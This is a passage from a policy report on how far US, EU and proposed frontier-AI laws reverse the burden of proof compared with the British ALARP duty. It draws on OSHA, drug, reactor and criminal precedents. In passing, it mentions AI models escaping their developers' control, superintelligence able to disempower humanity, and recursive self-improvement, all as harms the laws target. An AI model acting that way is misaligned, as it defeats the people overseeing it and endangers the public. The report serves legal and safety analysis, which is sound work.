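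The feasibility test asks only whether the industry can bear a measure's cost, so it and an ALARP duty can give opposite answers:

| Situation | Feasibility test for toxic substances | ALARP duty |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap measure would remove a small risk | Not required if the risk is not significant | Required |
| The risk is significant, and the industry can afford a measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit | Required | Not required |
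| The risk is significant, and a measure is worth its cost but would ruin the industry | Not required | Required, because HSE ignores ability to pay |

For a rich industry, a feasibility test could therefore be stricter than an ALARP duty once the agency had proved a significant risk.

Justice Powell came closest to the British test when he wrote in the benzene case that a standard is not feasible if its cost is "wholly disproportionate" to the expected benefits. No other Justice joined that opinion, and Powell took no part in the Cotton Dust decision.

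A 1978 law requires offshore drillers to use the best and safest technology that is economically feasible wherever equipment failure would significantly affect safety, unless the Secretary responsible finds the extra benefits "clearly insufficient to justify the incremental costs". The Supreme Court cited this clause to show that when Congress wants costs compared with benefits, it says so explicitly. Like an ALARP duty, the clause favours safety, but it leaves the decision to an official and does not expressly require the driller to prove anything.

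### The general duty clause

OSHA can also act where it has written no specific standard. The Act's general duty clause requires every employer to provide a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The clause resembles the general duties in the British Act, but under it the government must prove what the employer should have done.

The rule comes from a case about an accident at a motel construction site in Virginia. O. C. Smith, a foreman, was riding on the running board of a front-end loader when its engine stalled on a ramp. He jumped off, and the machine toppled onto him. The company had an oral policy against such rides, but a supervisor had stopped four or five other employees in two years. The commission that hears contested OSHA cases imposed a $300 fine, and its members suggested that the company could have put the policy in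 writing, posted signs, threatened to dismiss offenders or provided other transport.

In *National Realty and Construction Company, Inc. v. OSHRC*, Wright (1973), writing for a federal appeals court, reversed the commission's decision against the company. He thought the accident was probably preventable, but the government had offered no evidence at the hearing about what would have prevented it, and the commission's suggestions came too late for the company to answer them. The government had to specify the steps the employer should have taken and show "the feasibility and likely utility of those measures". Wright observed that violations of so broad a duty "exist almost everywhere", and that without this requirement officials could pick defendants almost at will. Another appeals court restated the test in *Champlin Petroleum Company v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, requiring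 the government to show that feasible measures would have materially reduced the likelihood of the injury.

Much like the Australian model Act, this rule makes the regulator name the missing precaution and prove that it was worth taking. The clause would also be a poor model for AI because it covers only recognised hazards. Wright added that an employer need not use methods so untested or expensive that safety experts would largely agree they were infeasible. A developer could therefore argue that an unprecedented danger was not a recognised hazard, and that an experimental safeguard was too untested to be required.

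The burden of proof can move to the employer once a regulation names the safeguard. In 1973 a roof repairer stepped on a plastic skylight and fell 25 feet to his death. An OSHA regulation required either a railing around such openings or a cover that could hold a 200-pound person. The employer argued that the government had to prove that one of these was feasible on that roof. Roney (1977), in *Ace Sheeting and Repair Company v. Occupational Safety & Health Review Commission*, rejected the argument and upheld a $30 fine. He reasoned that if a railing or cover was impossible, the employer knew this "better than anyone else". Employers could also object while OSHA was writing the rule and ask for an exemption afterwards.

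Roney distinguished regulations that specify a method from those that demand only a result. In a case involving the second kind, General Electric had provided safety glasses but some employees did not wear them, and the government had to prove what more the company could have done. An AI agency could use the same distinction. If it required a specific filter, it would have to justify that rule once, and each developer without the filter might then have to prove that the filter was infeasible for its own model.

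### Drugs and reactors

Before a company can sell a new drug in the US, it must show the FDA that the drug is safe and provide substantial evidence that it works. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA must refuse an application if the company's tests "do not show that such drug is safe" for its proposed use, so the company does not get approval if the FDA is undecided.

Congress imposed these requirements after disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. The law had not required its maker to test it for safety. A 1938 Act made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress amended the law to also require proof of effectiveness and the FDA's approval.

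Nuclear power began as a federal monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors, but only under licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules put the burden of proof on the applicant. Before a plant can operate, the Commission must find reasonable assurance that the plant will not endanger the public.

Once the plant has its licence, part of the burden of proof shifts to the Commission's staff. If they want to add a requirement, they must generally show that it would substantially increase safety and justify its cost, unless it is needed for adequate protection of the public. The Commission also requires licensees to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a standard similar to ALARP.

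Congress never explained in one place why it treated drugs and reactors differently from workplaces, but several reasons are plausible. A drug company or reactor operator asks permission to do something new, and it has designed the product and run the tests. A workplace standard applies to many businesses already operating. OSHA's research arm had listed 2,415 possible workplace carcinogens, and making industry prove a safe level for each could have cost a great deal for little benefit. In the debates on the 1970 Act, Senator Dominick warned that a literal duty to protect every worker from any harm could "close every business in this nation". Congress also refused to let the Secretary of Labor shut down dangerous plants without going to court.

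On most of these points, a new frontier model resembles a drug or a reactor more than a workplace. Few companies make such models, each release is new, and the developer has most of the evidence. The comparison is weaker for models that many people already use, because withdrawing them would disrupt existing businesses.

### Limits on reversing the burden in a criminal trial

The cases so far concerned regulations, licences and civil fines. The US Constitution restricts Congress more tightly if it wants to punish developers as criminals, because due process requires the prosecution to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Two murder cases show how far a legislature can avoid this requirement by calling a fact a defence rather than an element of the crime.

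Maine law once presumed that an intentional, unlawful killing was malicious, and therefore murder, unless the accused proved that he had acted in the heat of passion after sudden provocation. In *Mullaney v. Wilbur* (1975), the Supreme Court unanimously held this unconstitutional because it made the accused disprove malice, which was what distinguished murder from manslaughter in Maine.

In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Court upheld, by five votes to three, a New York law that reduced murder to manslaughter if the accused proved that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance. New York defined murder as intentionally causing another person's death, without mentioning malice. The prosecution had proved every element of that definition, and a claim of emotional disturbance did not contradict any of them. Powell, who had written the *Mullaney* opinion, objected in dissent that Maine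 could now achieve the forbidden result by rewording its statute. The majority replied that there were constitutional limits on such redefinition, but did not say exactly where they lay.

A US law that directly copied the British arrangement could fail under *Mullaney*, because reasonable practicability is part of the definition of the British duty. If a US law made it a crime to omit reasonably practicable precautions, the omission would be an element of the offence, and the prosecution would have to prove it.

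*Patterson* suggests that Congress could instead make it a crime to release a model that exposes the public to a serious risk, and provide a separate defence for a developer that proves that every further precaution was grossly disproportionate. This would probably have a better chance in court, but Powell's objection could still apply. If nearly every frontier model posed a serious risk, nearly every developer would be guilty unless it could prove the defence, and a court might decide that Congress had exceeded the limits that *Patterson* left undefined.

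Neither decision applies to genuinely civil penalties. Most violations of the 1970 Act lead only to civil fines, but a wilful breach of a specific standard that kills a worker can be a crime. Congress could therefore make developers prove gross disproportion in civil cases and leave the burden of proof on the prosecution in criminal cases.

### A vague AI statute after *Loper Bright*

Suppose Congress told an agency to ensure that frontier AI models are "safe", and the agency interpreted this as an ALARP duty with a reverse burden. Until 2024, a court that found the statute ambiguous had to accept any permissible interpretation by the agency. This rule was called *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 case.

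In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, which had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may learn from an agency's experience, especially on technical matters, but they must adopt the best reading of the statute even when it is ambiguous.

The AI agency would struggle to show that its interpretation was the best. Its opponents could point out, as Stevens did in 1980, that Congress has shifted the burden openly when it wanted to. They could also cite his remark that, without a clear mandate, it was unreasonable to assume Congress had given OSHA "unprecedented power over American industry". The Supreme Court repeated a similar warning in 2024, that Congress rarely grants extraordinary regulatory power through vague terms.

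Even if a US law used the words "reasonably practicable", a court might read them without the British weighting towards safety. It might treat "practicable" like "feasible" and ask only whether developers could bear the cost. Or it might stress "reasonably" and weigh costs evenly against benefits, as US courts have done under laws on "unreasonable risk".

Congress can still give an agency discretion. One of the Supreme Court's examples is a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and expressly lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission define that term. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains that when Congress has delegated authority, courts check that the agency has stayed within the limits of that authority and given a reasoned decision.

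*Loper Bright* also kept the more deferential review of an agency's factual findings. A court would decide for itself whether the statute puts the burden of proof on the developer, but would normally give the agency more leeway on whether a particular filter works. The decision interprets a federal law on federal agencies, so it does not bind state courts interpreting state AI laws.

### What Congress would have to write

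If Congress required a licence for each frontier model, the developer would be the applicant and would probably have the burden even if the statute did not mention it. A duty that applied without a licence would need explicit wording. For civil cases, the central clause might read:

> In any civil proceeding under this section, the developer shall have the burden of proving, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the cost of any further measure to reduce the risk would have been grossly disproportionate to the reduction.

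"Preponderance of the evidence" is the American term for "more likely than not". The clause is invented, and it would need support from other parts of the statute:

- **Significant risk.** A court might follow the benzene case and require the agency to prove a significant risk before the developer had to prove anything. If Congress did not want this, it could apply the duty to every model above a stated level of capability.
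- **Cost.** The statute would have to define gross disproportion and say whether a developer's inability to pay counts. It should also say whether the model's lost usefulness is a cost.
- **The missing measure.** After *National Realty*, a court might expect the agency to name the safeguard and show that it would work. Congress could accept that and shift only the question of cost, or require the developer to justify every safeguard it left out.
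- **Delegation.** If the agency is to set thresholds or define terms as the technology changes, Congress should name those terms and expressly authorise the agency to define them.
- **Crimes.** Any criminal offence should list its elements separately from the defence, and the elements should describe conduct that Congress could justifiably punish if there were no defence at all.

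## What do frontier AI laws and bills require instead?

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and control catastrophic risks. None imposes an ALARP duty or reverses the burden of proof. California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The EU asks developers to decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. In the US Congress, one bill would make the largest developers hire outside assessors, and another would ban superintelligent AI.

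### SB 1047: from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in February 2024. Early versions let a developer exempt a model from most of the bill's duties by determining before training that it would have no hazardous capability. The developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such a capability, a standard that a later amendment softened to "provide reasonable assurance". Developers of models without this exemption would have had to certify compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury.

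This resembled the proposals for affirmative safety, since a developer with no evidence could not honestly claim the exemption. But the developer made the determination itself and could begin training without the agency's agreement.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in July 2024 that it would support the bill only with amendments. It objected to the state enforcing precautions before any harm had occurred, and wanted the law to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. In such a case, a court would consider the quality of the company's safety plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

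The legislature accepted much of this in August. It replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and dropped the new agency and the certification under penalty of perjury. It also limited the main civil penalty to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the last two amended versions to 19 and 22 August. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but added that "we are not certain of this". OpenAI still opposed the bill and argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead.

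The California Legislature's final text (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol, make sure it could shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage. The developer then had to test the model before using or releasing it, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

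The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year and send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance, which had to assess the risk that the developer's protocol might not be enough. But the first statement was due up to 30 days after release, so it was not a request for permission. If the Attorney General thought a developer had broken the law, he had to sue and prove it, because the bill kept the usual burden of proof in civil cases.

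For a first violation, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and for later violations 30%. If that computing power cost $100 million, the limits were $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders.

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest models could create a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This objection concerns which models to cover and doesn't address whether reasonable care was the right standard for them.

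### Why reasonable care is weaker than an ALARP duty

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of American negligence law. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care", a rule cited in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand expressed the standard as a formula, under which a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

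Hand's formula is the ALARP inequality with a disproportion factor of 1. The invented plant's safeguard costs £4 million a year and saves one expected life, worth £2 million. Under Hand's formula, the plant may leave it out, but an ALARP duty with a factor of 3 requires it because it costs less than the £6 million limit. An ALARP duty therefore requires safeguards costing between £2 million and the ALARP limit, which reasonable care does not.

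In real trials, juries do not have to use Hand's formula, and many jurors would think a company careless if it refused to spend £4 million to halve the chance of killing 1,000 people. Under an ALARP duty, the law gives safety this extra weight, so the result depends less on the jury's sympathies.

SB 1047 also treated industry practice differently from British law. It listed four factors for judging reasonable care, and one was whether the developer's protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with similarly powerful models. No factor was conclusive, but a developer could have defended a weak protocol by pointing out that its rivals' protocols were no better. In Britain, HSE decides which industry practices are good enough to satisfy the law.

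The burden of proof matters separately from the standard of care. SB 1047 would have put the burden on the state, so the state would have lost if the evidence about a safeguard's value was evenly balanced. Reversing the burden would have made the developer lose instead, even under the same reasonable care standard.

SB 1047 was potentially stricter in one respect, because it would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk no matter how careful the developer had been. HSE's upper limit on risk similarly applies even to a company that has taken every reasonable precaution. But the bill gave no figure for unreasonable risk, and a court might have judged whether a risk was unreasonable by weighing the model's benefits against its dangers.

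### The state laws that passed

A year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill by the same senator, *California SB 53* (2025). It includes a finding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but its binding sections do not make this a duty. They require large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, report on new models before release, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They also forbid false statements about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and would have to prove that the developer broke the law.

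Under SB 53, a developer that makes modest commitments and meets them is at less risk of prosecution than one that falls short of ambitious commitments. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

This approach rests on the view that governments do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that governments could entrench bad policies by acting too early or leave society exposed by acting too late. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies have the power to check what they say. The report predicts that the law will produce information for stronger policies later. An ALARP duty could be one of these policies, since published frameworks would help a regulator work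 out what good practice is.

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

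Illinois has also enacted a law of this kind, SB 315. *Trust but Verify* says that SB 53 inspired it. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which says that state laws requiring published frameworks do not guarantee that the frameworks are adequate.

### The EU's test of acceptable risk

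The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to assess and mitigate that risk. The Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not follow the code must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

Under the code's safety chapter, the developer defines risk tiers, mainly by a model's capabilities, and decides which tiers are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards fail. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures, such as adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, and then reassess the risks. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable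 and what would invalidate that reasoning.

Of the texts in force, the code comes closest to *Affirmative safety*, because the developer has to make a positive case to a regulator. The main difference is that the developer, not the regulator, sets the threshold. The AI Office can challenge the developer's choice, but the code contains no figure like HSE's 1 in 1,000. A developer whose risk is already acceptable does not have to add a cheap safeguard that an ALARP duty would require, which is also true of the thresholds in *Affirmative safety*.

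The developer has to justify its decision, but it does not bear the legal burden when the Commission seeks a fine. The Commission must find that the developer broke the Act intentionally or negligently. Since August 2026, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two committees that day. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

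The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of audit. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor each year to check whether the developer had followed it. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, would also have to hire an assessor licensed by the Department of Commerce. The assessor would judge whether the framework and the developer's other precautions were adequate, and report at least every six months.

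The assessor judges whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

The FRONTIER Act's test weighs the benefits and risks of the model as a whole, so it lets a more useful model carry more avoidable risk. An ALARP duty applies to each precaution. Suppose the invented plant produces goods worth £100 million a year to society, and its expected harm without the safeguard is two deaths a year, valued at £4 million. Even if the safeguard cost only £10,000, the plant would pass the FRONTIER Act's test without it, because the plant's benefits far outweigh its risk. An ALARP duty would require the plant to install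 the safeguard.

The bill also does not require developers to pass the assessment. After a critical report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor what it had done or intended to do, and the assessor would have another seven to say whether that was enough. The developer would then have to send the assessor's opinion to the government. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an assessor, give it access, respond or publish the results, but no express penalty for ignoring the assessor's advice. The Commerce Department could change this through regulations, since the bill tells it to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory and to set minimum requirements for frameworks.

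If a model posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, use or release. At a hearing, the Secretary, not the developer, would "bear the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". The procedure would help the government in other ways. The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Final orders would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Breaching an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful breach could bring up to 10 years in prison.

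The bill does reverse a burden of proof, but it places that burden on the assessor. If a model that the assessor had verified had inadequate safeguards, the assessor would lose its licence unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to act was the cause. The drafters were evidently willing to make a company account for its own precautions when they thought it was best placed to do so.

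The bill's coverage could shrink over time. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. ARI warns in its blueprint that more efficient training may let models below the threshold match today's frontier models. ARI wants the regulator to review the threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

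The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the kind of law this covers. A state ALARP duty might still be allowed, because a requirement to install a safeguard does not concern disclosure, auditing or reporting. But the state would have trouble enforcing that duty if it could not also require a safety case or an outside check.

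### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying it. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

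The ban allows no defence of reasonable practicability. A developer could prove that it had taken every conceivable precaution and still be guilty, because building the system is itself the offence.

The bill would ban both superintelligence and any system with one of six "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The article says the bill's sponsors have said today's models can automate such research, so the bill would apparently outlaw models already in use. The article also says the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

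The bill would pause development of other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deployment, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. A developer would probably have to satisfy the department that its system was safe, as a drug company has to satisfy the FDA. The department's rules would determine how safe a system had to be, and could in principle include an ALARP test.

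The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. Casar has said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress.

### The texts compared

| Text | Standard of safety | Who must show what, and to whom | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
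|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | The Attorney General must prove a breach to a civil court | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, plus damages | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a framework and follow it | The Attorney General must prove a breach to a civil court | $1 million per violation | In force |
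| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a framework and follow it | The state must prove a breach to a civil court | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk is acceptable by the developer's own criteria | The developer must justify its decision to the AI Office, but the Commission must establish a breach | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | In use |
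| FRONTIER Act | Follow a framework. For the largest developers, an assessor judges whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The assessor reports to the Commerce Department, and the Secretary must justify an emergency order at a hearing | $1 million a day, or $10 million a day and prison for defying an emergency order | Not passed |
| Sanders–Casar bill | No superintelligence or precursor traits, and federal approval for other advanced systems | The developer needs the new department's approval before deployment | 20 years in prison, or the "corporate death penalty" for companies | Not passed |

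### Does any text require adequate precautions?

In July 2026, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* concluded that "no law on the books and no proposal on offer" required a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. ARI was about to publish its own proposal, so it had a reason to stress the gap. It also claimed that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the previous two years, and that no outside standard existed to prevent this.

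The finding is right about the state laws, which hold developers to the commitments they choose to make, and about another federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. As drafted in the U.S. Senate, that bill would ban developers from deploying an advanced system unless they had joined a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. It would require developers to take part in the tests, but not to pass them.

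The FRONTIER Act defines adequate precautions and provides for close scrutiny of whether the largest developers have them, but it mostly leaves whether to require them to future regulations. ARI's finding is a fair description of the bill's text, though perhaps not of the law that would result.

The finding is too sweeping if it extends to Europe, because the AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risk, and under the code they should not proceed while that risk is unacceptable. However, a developer that chooses its own criteria might be able to make almost any risk count as acceptable, depending on how firmly the AI Office challenges those criteria. The office has had the power to back its challenges with fines only since August 2026.

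American legislators had also proposed such a requirement before. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, even if the developer had faithfully followed its framework, but neither ban became law. The Sanders–Casar bill, which would require federal approval for deployment, came two months after ARI's finding.

ARI's own blueprint would fill the gap with minimum federal standards that rise as safety research improves. If one developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could require the others to adopt it in the next round of standards, much as HSE can recognise a new practice as good practice. Government examiners would check both that a developer followed its framework and that the framework met the standards.

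The blueprint also recommends a rule that resembles a reverse burden. If the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute, the developer should halt further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved. An undecided question would count against the developer, as it does against a British employer under section 40. But section 40 takes effect at the end of a trial, after the prosecution has proved that people were exposed to a real risk, whereas ARI's rule would take effect as soon as there was a dispute. A drafter would therefore have to specify who may raise a dispute and how much evidence they need.

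## How have AI companies and regulators responded?

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies argued publicly about two questions close to a reverse burden of proof: who must persuade a court before the US government can block a dangerous model, and whether a developer must show that its safeguards are sufficient before it builds something more capable. Neither question is about ALARP itself. HSE, the British regulator, applies the ALARP standard to the use of AI at work, but not to the training and release of frontier models.

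### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

The draft would let the government block a model only in narrow circumstances. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only a federal court could order the block, at the Commerce Department's request, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model. The department would have to present evidence showing a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a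 biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The figures match those in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026. The two texts differ mainly in who decides and in how much the government's own judgement counts. The table draws on the account of the draft in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
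|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Who has to make the case | The Secretary, at a hearing | The Commerce Department, in court |
| How a court treats the government's view | It overturns a final order only if the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful | It decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators |
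| Outside evaluators | The Commerce Department licenses those who assess the largest developers | They register with the department and certify themselves |
| Who can tighten the rules later | The Commerce Department, by regulation | Only Congress |

US courts normally give an agency some leeway on the facts, and *Loper Bright* left that leeway in place. The words "without deference" in Anthropic's draft would remove it. A judge would decide afresh whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and the department's scientists would have no initial advantage over the developer's.

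Suppose government testers report that users can easily evade a model's filter for biological weapons, the developer's testers report that users cannot, and the judge finds both equally credible. The Commerce Department would lose under Anthropic's draft, and the model would stay on the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could already have suspended the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. If the Secretary then found the government's testers more convincing, a court would probably let the final order stand.

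A rule copied from section 40, the British reverse burden, would not help the government in that dispute, which is about whether the model is dangerous, because a British prosecutor has to prove the danger. It would help if both sides agreed that the filter leaked and disagreed only about whether a better one was worth its cost. Anthropic's draft has no test of whether a better safeguard is worth its cost for a model below the thresholds. The Commerce Department could not block such a model under the draft, even if the developer had left out a cheap safeguard against a danger that might kill 40 people.

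### The objections and Anthropic's reply

Advocates of AI safety regulation criticized the draft within days. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators who could certify themselves would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Under the draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, but the department would still have to build its own case for the court.

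Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected to how the court would weigh that case. The draft instructed judges to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but did not instruct them to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The omission may matter less than it seems, since the judge would already have found an imminent risk of 50 deaths. Still, the draft would give the developer a list of harms to cite against an order at the last step, where an ALARP test would favour safety.

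Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim complained that the Commerce Department would then be unable to set its own standards, so only a new Act of Congress could strengthen the rules. But he thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research.

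Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied over the weekend after the leak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes most of the reply and argues with it point by point. Cimino acknowledged the complaint that the draft put "too high a burden of proof on Commerce", but said the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that the government could never use the power when needed. He compared the procedure to how US law handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers.

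The comparison is partly fair, because the Secretary of Labor also has to go to court to shut down a dangerous workplace. But Mowshowitz points out that under the same provision a judge can issue a temporary restraining order before the employer has received notice. He also argues that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He would let the government suspend a model first and argue about it afterwards, which he says it has already done, in an improvised way, with Anthropic's Fable 5.

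His other objection is that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. The usual reason for placing the burden of proof on a company is that it knows more than the regulator. Anthropic's draft would instead place the burden on the government, which has less information, and limit how the government could learn more.

Critics attributed the draft to Anthropic's quarrels with the Trump administration. Hashim said it came from a company trying to protect itself after being targeted by a capricious executive. If that is right, fear of the administration is a sensible reason to involve a judge, but a weaker reason to tell the judge to give no special weight to evaluators who are independent of the administration.

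Cimino promised to revise the draft, and his firmest commitment concerned state laws. He wanted to make it clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its model. He also wrote that it was probably time to look at the thresholds again, but he offered only to continue discussing the burden of proof.

### Amodei's five principles

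Anthropic's chief executive proposed a different approach six weeks later, on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace frontier AI development as a whole.

Amodei wants the government to be able to block any release, training or internal use that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", with a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The October draft required an imminent danger and a petition to a court. The November wording omits both requirements and covers unreleased models.

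It also doesn't settle who would bear the burden of proof on whether a risk is acceptable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, thinks the principles come close to a licence to train. A licence would probably require the developer to show that the risk was acceptable, as with drugs and reactors. If Congress let developers proceed until an agency ordered them to stop, the agency would probably have to show that the risk was unacceptable.

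Amodei is clearer about liability. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that companies should pay for harms they cause "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them. This is the ordinary negligence standard, which is weaker than an ALARP duty and requires the injured person to prove the case. Amodei also wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. That goes well beyond the revision Cimino had promised.

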